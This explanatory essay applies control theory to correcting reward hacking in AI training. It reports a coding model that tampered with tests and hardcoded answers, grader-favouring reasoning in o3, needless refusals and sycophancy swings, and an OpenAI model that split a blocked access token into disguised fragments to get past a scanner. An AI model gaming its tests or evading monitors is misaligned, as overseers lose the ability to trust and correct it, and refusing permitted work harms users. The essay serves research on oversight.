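A model trained on one exploit can start out using the next one more often. Khalifa and colleagues tested some of their models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Before training on the number puzzle, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in 4% of its solutions that passed the visible tests, and after training it cheated in 41%. The technique also changed, from tampering with the tests to writing the expected answers into the code. At a growth rate of 0.1, an exploit takes 32 steps to reach half of attempts if it starts at 4%, but only four if it starts at 41%. A team that repairs one exploit and keeps the same model may therefore have much less time to catch the next.

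Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to explain why traits spread in this way. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what will be rewarded and doing that. The intuition is that a general strategy can earn a reward at every step, while a trick for one environment earns a reward only when that environment comes up. Lambert estimates that current large runs use around a million environments.

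In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning can likewise start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough. The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This was a small replication on one model, so it does not settle whether the prediction holds in general.

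### Choosing an evaluation interval

A team can work out how often to evaluate as follows.

1. Measure the growth rate. Take a known exploit, or plant one, and record its share of attempts during a pilot run. Convert the shares to log-odds and find the slope. If the share rises from 2% at step 40 to 12% at step 60, the rate is about 0.095 per step.
2. Repeat the pilot run several times and plan for the fastest growth, since runs of the same recipe differ so much.
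3. Choose the smallest share that an evaluation should reliably catch. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, divide three by that share. Catching an exploit at 2% takes about 150 attempts.
4. Choose the largest share that would be acceptable before someone pauses the run.
5. Use the logistic formula to find the number of steps between the two shares. Subtract the steps that will pass while the team scores the attempts and pauses the run. The remainder is the longest safe interval.

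Suppose the growth rate is 0.2, the team can catch an exploit once it appears in 2% of attempts, and it wants to pause the run before that share reaches 20%. The share takes 12.5 steps to rise from 2% to 20%. If scoring and pausing take half an hour and each step takes four minutes, the run advances 7.5 steps before it stops, so the team has to evaluate every five steps. If it checks 600 attempts instead of 150, it can catch the exploit at 0.5% and evaluate every 12 steps. If the team repaired the reward while the run continued, it would have to allow for a delay of more than 7.5 steps.

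The attempts should come from the training environment, because a separate test without the loophole will not reveal the exploit. Training has already produced them, so most of the work is checking them. Automatic detectors help, but false alarms limit how early they can be trusted. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes detectors for games and simulated robots that caught 81.7% of hacking episodes, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. That precision would fall sharply for a rare exploit. If one attempt in a thousand contains the exploit and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises at least ten false alarms for every real one, and a person has to sort through them.

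*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studies what models learn before reward hacking becomes visible, including the ability to predict which answers the proxy will accept. Testing for that ability might show that a model is close to exploiting its grader while the exploit is still too rare to find by sampling.

The calculation also works in reverse, to judge an existing schedule. With the same half-hour response and limits of 2% and 20%, evaluating every 50 steps is frequent enough only for exploits that grow more slowly than about 0.044 per step. By the estimates above, all five rarer words in Prime Intellect's experiment grew faster than that.

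## Testing whether a delayed correction loop is stable

Pausing a training run stops the exploit from spreading while people repair the proxy. If the system keeps running, the error changes before each correction takes effect, so a correction in the right direction can do harm because it is late.

Most people have overcorrected the temperature of a shower because of a delay. The water is cold, so you turn up the heat. Nothing happens, because the hot water is still in the pipe, so you turn it up further. When the hot water arrives, it is too hot. *The shower equation* (Budd, 2021) uses this example to introduce the mathematics of delay, which can be used to predict whether a correction loop will settle or swing back and forth. Proxies may not behave enough like showers for the comparison to hold, but the simple cases show what delay alone can do.

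### An error corrected late

Let x(t) be the error at time t, here the number of degrees by which the water is too hot. It is negative when the water is too cold. Its rate of change, x′(t), is how fast the error is rising. Suppose that the person adjusts the tap in proportion to the error and that the water responds at once:

x′(t) = −k · x(t).

The correction gain, k, measures how strongly the person reacts. If k is 0.1 per second, water 10 degrees too cold warms by 1 degree per second, slowing to half a degree per second when it is 5 degrees too cold. The error shrinks smoothly to zero, and a higher gain only makes it shrink faster.

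Now let the water take τ seconds to arrive. The temperature then changes according to the error the person felt τ seconds ago:

x′(t) = −k · x(t − τ).

This loop may settle or swing ever more widely. The border between the two is a swing that stays the same size forever, such as x(t) = cos(ωt), where a larger ω means a faster swing and a full cycle takes 2π/ω seconds. The rate of change of this swing is −ω sin(ωt). The right-hand side of the equation becomes −k cos(ωt − ωτ), which equals

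−k cos(ωτ) · cos(ωt) − k sin(ωτ) · sin(ωt).

The two sides agree at every moment only if cos(ωτ) = 0 and k sin(ωτ) = ω. The smallest solution is ωτ = π/2, which gives k = ω. A steady swing therefore first becomes possible when kτ = π/2, or about 1.57.

At that point the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so each cycle lasts four times the delay. The person turns the tap hardest when the water is coldest, but the extra heat arrives as the temperature is passing the right level and pushes it too high.

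When kτ is very small, the error dies away. As kτ increases, the error can start to grow only after kτ passes a value at which the error oscillates with constant amplitude. The smallest such positive value is π/2, so the loop is stable for every positive kτ below π/2.

A loop can be stable and still overshoot. To find out when it avoids this, try a smooth decay, x(t) = e<sup>−st</sup>, where s is the rate at which the error shrinks. Putting this into the equation gives s = k · e<sup>sτ</sup>, or

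kτ = sτ · e<sup>−sτ</sup>.

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1/e, or about 0.37, when sτ = 1. If kτ is greater than that, the error cannot decay smoothly and must swing past zero. In a shower with a ten-second delay, this happens when k is above about 0.037 per second. Budd plots the cases 0.25, 1 and 2.

| kτ | Gain per second | Overshoot | Size of the error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
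| 0.25 | 0.025 | No | Halves every 19 seconds |
| 0.37 (1/e) | 0.037 | No | Halves about every 7 seconds |
| 1 | 0.10 | Yes | Halves every 22 seconds |
| 1.57 (π/2) | 0.157 | Yes | Stays the same |
| 2 | 0.20 | Yes | Doubles every 40 seconds |

The person who reacts at a gain of 0.037 gets a comfortable shower sooner than the one who reacts nearly three times as strongly. No gain can make the error shrink at a long-run rate above 1/τ, which the loop reaches when kτ is 1/e. At lower gains, the error decays smoothly but more slowly. At higher gains, substituting a decaying oscillation into the equation gives sτ = ωτ/tan(ωτ) for the oscillation that fades most slowly, where s is its decay rate and ω is its angular frequency. This value is always less than 1, so the decay rate is again below 1/τ.

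A team can estimate k and τ from its own records. Suppose it responds to a 10-point error with changes that reduce the error by 2 points a day once they take effect. The gain k is then 0.2 per day. With a lag of six days, kτ is 1.2, so the error will overshoot but settle. At nine days, kτ is 1.8 and the swings will grow. A quicker check is to look at the length of the cycle. If a measure rises and falls over a period of about four times the lag, the corrections themselves may be causing the swings, and the team should try smaller ones.

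Some corrections take effect within a day, and others need weeks. Bernard (2009) proves in *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* that if a loop is stable with one fixed delay, it is also stable when the correction is spread over several delays with the same average, provided that very long delays are rare enough. A stability test can therefore safely use the average delay. The proof assumes that the spread of delays stays the same over time, so it doesn't cover a team whose repairs all slow down during a crisis.

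### Correction in rounds

Many teams make corrections at set times, such as once a week. Let x(n) be the error in round n, and let g be the share of the measured error that the team tries to remove in each round. If the measurements are d rounds old, then

x(n + 1) = x(n) − g · x(n − d).

With no delay, each round multiplies the error by 1 − g, so the error shrinks as long as g is between 0 and 2. If g = 1, the team removes exactly the error it measures and finishes in one round.

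The same policy fails if the measurements are one round old. Suppose the error has been 100 for a while. The team removes 100, which brings it to zero. The next measurement still shows 100, so the team removes another 100. The errors run 100, 0, −100, −100, 0, 100 and then repeat forever.

The ceiling on g for any delay comes from trying a steady swing again, x(n) = cos(θn), where θ is the angle the swing covers in one round. Its change from one round to the next is

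cos(θ(n + 1)) − cos(θn) = −2 sin(θ/2) · sin(θ(n + ½)).

This has to equal −g cos(θ(n − d)). A sine is a cosine shifted by a quarter of a cycle, so the two match when θ(d + ½) = π/2 and g = 2 sin(θ/2). The upper limit on g is therefore 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)).

Levin and May (1976) established this limit in *A note on difference-delay equations*. In *The asymptotic stability of x<sub>n+1</sub> − x<sub>n</sub> + Ax<sub>n−k</sub> = 0*, Matsunaga gives it in the equivalent form 2 cos(dπ/(2d + 1)) and extends the analysis to two errors that affect each other. Trying a smoothly decaying solution, as in the shower example, gives the limit for settling without overshoot.

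| Age of the measurements (d) | g must be below | Highest g without overshoot | Cycle at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rounds | 2 | 1 | 2 rounds |
| 1 round | 1 | 0.25 | 6 rounds |
| 2 rounds | 0.618 | 0.148 | 10 rounds |
| 3 rounds | 0.445 | 0.105 | 14 rounds |

Suppose an assistant's answers are 100 words too long on average. Each week, its developers adjust a length penalty by enough to remove a share g of the measured excess. The table shows the excess in words, with negative numbers for answers that are too short.

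| Week | No delay, g = 1.2 | One week's delay, g = 1.2 | One week's delay, g = 0.5 | One week's delay, g = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −20 | −20 | 50 | 75 |
| 2 | 4 | −140 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | −1 | −116 | −25 | 31 |
| 4 | 0 | 52 | −25 | 19 |
| 5 | 0 | 191 | −13 | 11 |
| 6 | 0 | 129 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 | −101 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | −255 | 6 | 2 |

A gain of 1.2 works well without a delay but fails badly with one. The first week looks identical in both cases, so early success is poor evidence that a loop is stable. The team with g = 0.5 reaches zero in week 2, but its answers then become too short, and by week 8 the team with g = 0.25 is closer to the target.

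More frequent rounds help less than one might expect. A team that corrects weekly from two-week-old measurements must keep g below 0.618 per week. If it corrects daily from measurements that are still two weeks old, d becomes 14 and the limit is 0.108 per day, or 0.76 per week. Even continuous correction would raise the limit only to 0.79 per week. Keeping the weekly rounds and cutting the delay from two weeks to one raises it to 1 per week.

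### An error that grows by itself

In the cases so far, a slow team can always make the loop stable by reacting more gently. That remedy fails for an exploit that spreads, because a correction that is too gentle never catches up. With a growth rate of a, the equation becomes

x′(t) = a · x(t) − k · x(t − τ).

Any gain above a is enough to keep the loop stable if there is no delay, but a delayed correction is based on an earlier measurement, and the error has grown since the team took it.

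One way to see the effect is to compare the error with what it would have been after unopposed growth. Let y(t) = x(t) · e<sup>−at</sup>. If nobody corrects the error, y stays constant. With corrections, its rate of change is

y′(t) = −k · e<sup>−aτ</sup> · y(t − τ).

This is the shower equation again, with a weaker gain. In the shower, no gain could make the error shrink at a long-run rate above 1/τ, so y cannot shrink faster than that either. The error x also grows at rate a, which leaves it shrinking at a rate of at most 1/τ − a. That is positive only if

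aτ < 1.

An error that grows at rate a doubles every 0.693/a days, because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The delay has to be less than 1/a days, or 1.44 doubling times. If it is longer, no gain k makes this loop stable, and raising k only replaces steady growth with growing swings.

Hayes worked out the complete condition in *Roots of the Transcendental Equation Associated with a Certain Difference-Differential Equation* (1950). The gain has to be above a, aτ has to be below 1, and the gain also has an upper limit. For that limit, put the steady swing cos(ωt) into the equation once more. The two sides match when k cos(ωτ) = a and k sin(ωτ) = ω. Squaring and adding these gives ω = √(k² − a²), so the longest delay that a gain of k can tolerate is

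τ = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²).

*Stability region and critical delay* (Nishiguchi, 2021) gives an equivalent formula and uses it to derive Hayes's result in a new way. When a is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier limit, kτ = π/2. As k falls towards a, the tolerable delay rises towards 1/a but never reaches it.

Suppose an error doubles every two days. Its growth rate is 0.347 per day, and the delay has to be under 2.9 days.

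| Delay | Gains that work, per day | Gain that settles fastest | Best long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.35 to 2.9 | 0.87 | Error halves every 10 hours |
| 1 day | 0.35 to 1.36 | 0.52 | Error halves every 25 hours |
| 2 days | 0.35 to 0.58 | 0.37 | Error halves every 4.5 days |
| 2.5 days | 0.35 to 0.43 | 0.35 | Error halves every 13 days |
| 3 days | None | – | Error grows |

A loop with a 2.5-day delay can be stable, but the team would have to know the error's growth rate, set the gain very precisely, and wait almost two weeks each time the error halves. With a two-day delay, a gain of 0.45 per day works for an error that doubles every two days. It fails for one that doubles every day and a half, because that error grows at 0.46 per day, faster than the gain can correct it. With a 12-hour delay, a gain of 1 per day easily corrects both.

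In the invented customer-service example, the false promise doubled every week and the correction lag was 42 days. The longest workable lag at that growth rate is about 10 days, so adjusting the score in proportion to the observed problem could not have kept up. The same test applies to training, where the delay must be less than five steps if an exploit grows at 0.2 per step. The team in the earlier example took 7.5 steps to respond, so it has to pause the run.

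Some errors fade without correction, as when users learn to ignore a misleading answer. Nishiguchi's results also imply that if such an error fades at a rate of at least k, corrections cannot make the loop unstable, however late they arrive.

### What prediction can and cannot buy

The person in the shower could do better by remembering the adjustments they haven't felt yet. If they have turned up the heat twice in the past ten seconds, hotter water is already on its way, and it makes sense to wait for it.

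Engineers build this kind of memory into a controller called a Smith predictor. The controller contains a model of the system, including its delay. It uses the model to predict the effect of pending corrections and reacts to the error that will remain. It also compares the model's delayed output with the real measurements and adjusts when they differ.

Suppose the error does not grow by itself, and let u(t) be the correction ordered at time t, which takes effect τ later. The error expected at time t + τ is the error at time t minus all the corrections ordered during the past τ. If the controller sets u(t) to k times this expected error, the corrections taking effect at time t cancel out of the expected error's rate of change, and the expected error shrinks at rate k as if there were no delay. With a perfect model, the delay therefore no longer puts an upper limit on k.

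The team that removed its full measured error every round could use the same method. Suppose it orders a reduction of 100, and the next measurement also shows an error of 100. The team checks its records, sees that the measurement was taken before the reduction, and makes no further change, so the error stays at zero. A team that adjusts a score might only need a list of recent changes and the date each should show up in the data.

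Prediction cannot make the first correction arrive sooner or account for an exploit that nobody has noticed. Its accuracy also depends on the model. If the team expected its change to remove 100 words and the change removed only 60, the records would be off by 40 words until new measurements arrived.

Growth amplifies such mistakes. To predict a growing error, the controller multiplies today's error by e<sup>aτ</sup>, the growth during one delay, then subtracts the pending corrections, also scaled up for growth. With a perfect model, this would work for any delay, even one longer than 1.44 doubling times. But if the error doubles every two days and the delay is six days, a one-point measurement error makes the forecast wrong by eight points. If the true doubling time is 1.8 days, the error grows tenfold during the delay instead of eightfold, so a forecast made before any corrections is about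 a fifth too low.

The original Smith predictor is a poor choice for unstable systems because any small disturbance its model misses keeps growing in the real system, so the model and the system diverge. *A modified smith predictor with a new structure for unstable processes* proposes a version that can use the unstable model itself. Earlier modified versions relied on a stable model that did not match the process.

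Uncertainty about the delay sets a further limit. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, consider a controller whose designers don't know the true delay, so it has to work for every delay from zero up to some maximum. They cover all linear controllers whose rules stay fixed over time, a class far broader than a simple gain. If the error grows by itself, the maximum is always finite for these controllers. For a single growing error with no other complications, it is 2/a, or 2.9 doubling times, which is twice the limit for a simple gain. They show how to get arbitrarily close to this maximum but warn that the resulting controller may be too fragile for practical use. Controllers whose rules vary over time can, in theory, tolerate any delay.

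The maximum delay is lower when a correction first pushes the system in the wrong direction, as a repair might if it made a model worse before improving it. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) gives the limit in that case as 2/a − 2/z when z is greater than a. Here a is the growth rate, and z is smaller when the wrong-way response lasts longer. If a is 0.1 and z is 0.2, the limit would fall from 20 units of time to 10.

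### Margins for real systems

A loop just inside the stability limit may be unstable in practice, because the delay may be slightly longer or the gain slightly higher than estimated. Even if the loop is stable, every disturbance takes a long time to die away. Control engineers therefore use much stricter rules than the limit alone.

Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, recommend keeping the growth rate times the delay below about 0.3. This limits the delay to about 0.43 doubling times, or 21 hours for an error that doubles every two days. They would choose a larger safety margin for a system that has to be very robust.

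Any controller that stabilizes a growing error amplifies measurement errors at some frequency by a factor of at least e<sup>aτ</sup>, where a is the error's growth rate and τ is the delay. When the delay equals one doubling time, this factor is at least two. A team with that delay will sometimes respond to noise in its data by creating a real error at least twice as large as the noise.

Some amplification is unavoidable even without growth. A loop that suppresses slow disturbances usually makes certain faster ones worse, which engineers call the waterbed effect. Bode's integral formula shows that, on a logarithmic scale, the improvements and deteriorations over all frequencies cancel out if the system is stable without control. If the system has a growing error, the deteriorations exceed the improvements by an amount proportional to the growth rate. Better design can move the deterioration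 to frequencies where it does less harm but cannot remove it.

The control engineer Gunter Stein centred a 1989 lecture, *Respect the Unstable*, on this problem. In the published version (Stein, 2003), he explains it using the example of a broomstick balanced on a hand. A long stick falls slowly and is easy to balance. Shorter sticks fall faster, and below about a foot and a half, balancing one becomes very hard for a person. At that length, a small tilt doubles in about 0.15 seconds.

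Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth, the highest frequency at which the whole loop still responds predictably, should be at least ten times the growth rate. If a delay of τ limits the bandwidth to roughly 1/τ, the rule allows a delay of only about 0.14 doubling times, or about seven hours for an error that doubles every two days. The conversion is rough, but it suggests how far below the 2.9-day limit a cautious engineer would stay.

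The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, fell short of this rule. Its designers made it unstable to improve its performance, and in some conditions a small change in pitch doubled in about 0.12 seconds. The available bandwidth was only 6.7 times the growth rate, mainly because of the flexible airframe and the speed of the computers. Stein calculated that any controller with the desired performance would have to amplify some disturbances by a factor of about 1.75. Several design teams failed to find a controller that met the usual safety margins, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption. It completed 374 test flights without an accident, so a narrow margin does not guarantee failure.

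The equations above leave out Stein's warning that a controller must work all the time to contain a growing error. If an error doubles every two days, a week without corrections multiplies it by about 11.

Real corrections also have a maximum strength, but the equations let a correction grow as large as the error requires. Suppose an exploit corrupts customer records, doubling the number affected every two days, and a team can repair at most 100 a day. At 289 corrupted records, new damage appears as fast as the team can repair it. Above that number, the team falls further behind every day, whatever gain it chooses. If repairs start two days after the team notices the problem, the number doubles in the meantime, so the team has to notice before about 144 records are corrupted.

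A prototype of Sweden's Gripen fighter crashed in 1989 because of a limit like this. The aircraft was unstable by design, and its control surfaces could not move as fast as its control program required. Engineers redesigned the program, but a second aircraft crashed in 1993 for similar reasons, and they had to redesign it again to fix the problem.

Stein's most serious example is the Chernobyl reactor. At low power, more steam strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. The rules prohibited sustained operation there, but on the night of the accident the operators let the power fall far below the minimum, withdrew most of the control rods and switched off automatic shutdown circuits. When the power began to rise, the control system inserted the available rods at full speed. Stein estimates that the power was doubling about every 0.4 seconds, roughly the rate at which a ten-foot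 stick falls over. A person can balance a stick that long, but the rods were too weak and too slow to control the reactor, and the power rose to an estimated 100 times its rated capacity.

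## Where the control model fits proxy correction and where it fails

A laboratory that corrects a proxy must first construct the quantity it will control, whereas a reactor's operators already have a single quantity to control and instruments that measure it. The equation for a growing error, x′(t) = a · x(t) − k · x(t − τ), contains four quantities, and some are much easier to measure than others.

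| Term | What a laboratory can measure | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Error (x) | Share of audited attempts that use the exploit | Audits miss exploits that nobody knows to look for |
| Growth rate (a) | Slope of the log-odds over training steps | A released model's weights stay fixed, so growth comes from users copying a trick or from the next retraining |
| Delay (τ) | Time from first use to working repair, from incident records | The first use often comes to light only later, and every repair has its own delay |
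| Gain (k) | Reduction in error per day, divided by the error that prompted it | Teams choose reward weights and training examples, and the effect on the error is uncertain |

The error is measurable for some behaviours. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its model Claude. In those where people wanted personal guidance, it used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Sycophancy appeared in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). A correction sized for the average would be too weak for some topics and too strong for others.

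The control model's gain, k, has no exact counterpart in proxy correction. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes safety training for a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. Its developers raised the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 without adding general training data, and the model's refusals of harmless requests nearly doubled. They then kept the refusal examples fixed and raised the share of general data from 10% to 60% in steps. Needless refusals fell until the share reached 50%, then rose at 60%. The tests were small, so the last rise may be chance, but a constant k is clearly a rough approximation.

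Exploits also differ from water temperature in that an exploit's share can only be too high, since it cannot fall below zero. If a team corrects too hard, the excess shows up in another measurement, such as refusals of harmless requests. Overshoot in the equation's sense requires a behaviour that can go wrong in two directions, such as writing answers that are too long or too short.

### Punishment on a stale alarm

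Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, models the case where the misbehaving side responds to correction. Agents gain an advantage a from bad behaviour ("radical" behaviour, in the paper). An institution punishes it at a cost C, with a probability p that depends on how common the behaviour was τ ago. If x is the share of agents behaving badly, then

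x′(t) = x(t) · (1 − x(t)) · [a − C · p(x(t − τ))].

Without punishment, this is the logistic growth of an exploit during training. With punishment, the exploit's share can hold steady at a value x\*, where the expected penalty cancels the advantage. Small departures from x\* follow the shower equation with gain k = C · x\*(1 − x\*) · p′(x\*), where p′ is how steeply punishment rises with the share. The critical delay is therefore π/(2k). If the delay is longer, the share swings around x\* instead of settling there.

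Suppose an exploit has an advantage of 0.2 per day, the full penalty is 0.4, and the chance of punishment reaches one half when the exploit makes up 10% of behaviour. The steady share is then 10%. If the chance of punishment rises from 27% at a share of 5% to 73% at a share of 15%, the critical delay is 8.7 days. If it rises more steeply, from 5% to 95% over the same range, the critical delay is 2.9 days.

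The limit of 1.44 doubling times does not apply here, because punishment already cancels the exploit's growth at the steady share. A gentler reaction can therefore make a longer delay tolerable, but the exploit never goes away.

The shower equation predicts swings that widen forever once the delay passes a critical value. Itkin's full equation does not, because growth slows as the share approaches zero or 100%. Itkin proves that just beyond the critical delay, the swings settle at a constant size, which starts at zero and increases smoothly with the delay. The proof covers every logistic punishment curve with a steady share between zero and 100%, but it does not determine how large the swings become far beyond the critical delay.

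Itkin tested the idea in a less idealized setting by simulating 240 agents in a network of six communities. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs in which the radical share rose above 40% during the second half. Itkin calls this "runaway", but the average share in the second half of those runs never exceeded 30%.

| Delay (steps) | Fixed behaviour | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
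| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Reactive agents follow a simple rule with no memory, so they turn radical as soon as the alarm looks low. But the alarm is out of date, so many agents turn radical together and are punished later. Learning agents keep a running estimate of what each action has earned, including past punishments, so a single period of low alarm changes their behaviour less. They were steadier than reactive agents only under delay. With no delay, every reactive run was stable, compared with only about 42% of the learning runs. Agents with fixed behaviour were immune because they ignored the alarm, but this also meant that punishment could not improve them.

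It isn't obvious which of these agents a modern AI system resembles. During reinforcement learning, a model builds up habits over many steps, like the learning agents, but a deployed model that switches approach as soon as it is blocked is closer to the reactive ones.

Itkin calls the equation "a caricature, not a forecast", and also points out that delay does not always cause instability. In a class of step-by-step models that Iijima studied in 2012, the steady mix of behaviours stays stable however long the delay is.

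### Has delay caused overcorrection in AI systems?

AI developers have overcorrected. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back against users, acknowledged that this could feel excessive, and reduced the tendency in Claude Opus 4.5. When Anthropic had its models continue older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Haiku changed course appropriately 37% of the time and Opus 10%. Anthropic attributes the difference to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy, and nothing in its account suggests that a delay caused it.

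The dates are better documented for ChatGPT's swing from flattery to coldness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a flattering update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025. By 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. The next day it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Counted from the start of the release, the lag was about five days. In August, users complained that the new GPT-5 was too cold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the company made it friendlier, with no increase in flattery in internal tests.

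A five-day lag should produce a cycle of about 20 days, but the two complaints were more than three months apart and concerned different models. Retraining has a longer lag, which might fit better, but the published dates are not enough to tell. OpenAI attributed the original flattery to several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, that together weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy.

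Refusals have moved back and forth too. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns and would relax the restrictions (Axios, *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, 2025). In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI then acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant could be overly cautious or preachy, and promised fewer needless refusals. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor on self-harm tests, although online trials showed no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm.

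OpenAI later published scores for four releases on deliberately difficult prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers that did not break the rules.

| Category | 5.1 Instant | 5.2 Instant | 5.3 Instant | 5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 83.6% | 93.6% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 92.1% | 95.9% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 90.7% | 94.7% | 92.7% | 95.7% |
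| Hate | 92.3% | 85.2% | 90.4% | 82.7% |
| Gore | 84.4% | 76.6% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Extremism | 100% | 98.1% | 100% | 94.3% |

Every row except self-harm reverses direction at each release. In a single row, this is weak evidence of oscillation, because four unrelated random numbers would do the same 42% of the time. Five rows out of six is stronger evidence, but the rows are not independent, because all the scores in a column come from the same model. Even if the swings are real, their period doesn't match what delay would produce. In the round-by-round equation, measurements that are one round old produce a six-round cycle at the edge of stability, while current measurements with corrections that are too large produce a reversal every round.

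Overcorrection can also occur without any delay. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that models started refusing harmless requests early in safety training and eventually rejected more than 20% of requests that only looked harmful. Models trained on examples of refusal also learn to refuse requests that look similar. Likewise, training models only to correct users can teach them to disagree with everyone. To prevent this, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) trained models both to correct users who were wrong and to agree with users who were right.

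A single adjustment sometimes changes two behaviours. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models have no room to finish reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also makes them worse at correcting their own mistakes. When they have enough room, the two behaviours can be adjusted separately.

Large swings are not universal either. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal habits vary less between generations of a model family than between families. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found sharp differences within families. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a needless refusal rate of 46.3%, while later Gemini models had much lower rates.

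None of these cases shows that delay caused the overcorrection. Oversized corrections, one-sided training and trade-offs explain them at least as well. Better evidence would be a dated record of a team ordering further corrections while earlier ones were still taking effect.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Many exploits can be closed permanently. If an AI model passes coding tests by looking up a later version of the repository, removing that version ends the exploit, however late the removal comes. The control model fits such repairs poorly because there is no gain to tune, and a delay only adds to the harm done before the repair. It better suits the many repairs that are adjustable, such as penalties, monitoring thresholds and mixtures of training examples. It can also describe the combined share of all exploits if closing one leads the AI model to others.

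Unlike a shower, an optimizer may look for a way around its controls. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. When a scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt, the model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while the program ran. The agents in Itkin's simulations can only choose how radically to behave, so the simulations do not cover workarounds like this. A team can partly allow for them by measuring how soon a new variant appears after a block and treating that as the time available for a repair. If a variant appears within a single session, retraining will be too slow, and the session has to be stopped automatically, which OpenAI's new monitor can do.

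The lag grows when several exploits appear together, because the same engineers have to deal with all of them. Using the longest lag from the busiest period, rather than the average, allows for ordinary variation but not for a backlog that keeps growing. Delay can also make correction useless without causing swings. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026) cites a content moderation simulation by Truong and colleagues in which removing illegal posts had a negligible effect once the delay exceeded about two weeks.

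The most serious problem is that corrections respond only to the errors people detect. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts use exploits, and a monitor can recognize half of them. Two rounds of correction each remove 90% of the recognizable exploits that remain. The measured rate falls from 5% to 0.05%, but the true rate falls only from 10% to about 5%. If half of the removed exploits reappear in forms that the monitor misses, the loop is still stable, but it settles at a true rate of about 7.5%.

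Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection to OpenAI's handling of its long-running model in a July 2026 post on the Substack thezvi. The company had paused internal use, built tests from the observed failures and added monitoring. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. Mowshowitz argued that the model was still attempting them, and that patching one issue after another would eventually lead to disaster. He added that the known escapes were conspicuous because the model was mostly trying to report finished work, and that people might never find out if it escaped for other reasons.

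Mowshowitz accepts that repeated correction can work if people use each failure to find the underlying problem. OpenAI did some of this when it found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. Training them to remember kept them aligned for longer, though Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the main cause. A team can also keep a separate audit whose results never feed into training or the tuning of monitors, so that corrections do not select directly for exploits that pass it. The audit still fails if it misses the same exploits as the monitor, and faster correction does not solve that problem. In the second set of simulations, Itkin found that delay caused instability while classification errors caused a separate kind of harm, so each needed its own remedy.

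### A warning threshold

The equation gives an exact limit, but Itkin's simulated population had no sharp threshold. In one experiment with learning agents, runaway rose gradually from 10% of runs with no delay to 72% at a delay of 30 steps. A laboratory near its limit should expect swings that slowly worsen and are hard to distinguish from noise. If kτ approaches 1.57, or the lag approaches 1/a for an exploit that grows by itself, the team has good reason to shorten the lag or pause the system. A lower value does not show that the loop is safe, because the calculation leaves out undetected exploits and new ways around the correction. The calculation also cannot predict when a particular loop will fail.

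The case for measured reactions is somewhat stronger, at least for adjustable corrections. Itkin found that, with the delay fixed at 15 steps, more abrupt punishment raised runaway from 16% of runs to 64%. A team adjusting a penalty should therefore make one change, wait long enough for its effect to show, then decide on the next.

Caution in that sense can be the wrong policy when one kind of error does far more harm than the other. OpenAI deliberately made the first safeguards for its long-running model conservative, then tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Although this would look like an overcorrection on a chart, a few weeks of extra interruptions do much less harm than another escape would.

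## Auditing and repairing rewards during training

A team that finds an exploit during reinforcement learning has to either stop the run or repair the reward while the model keeps learning from it. Either way, the team samples the model's recent attempts, flags the suspicious ones, confirms that they contain exploits, fixes the flaw, verifies the fix, and decides whether to return to an earlier checkpoint.

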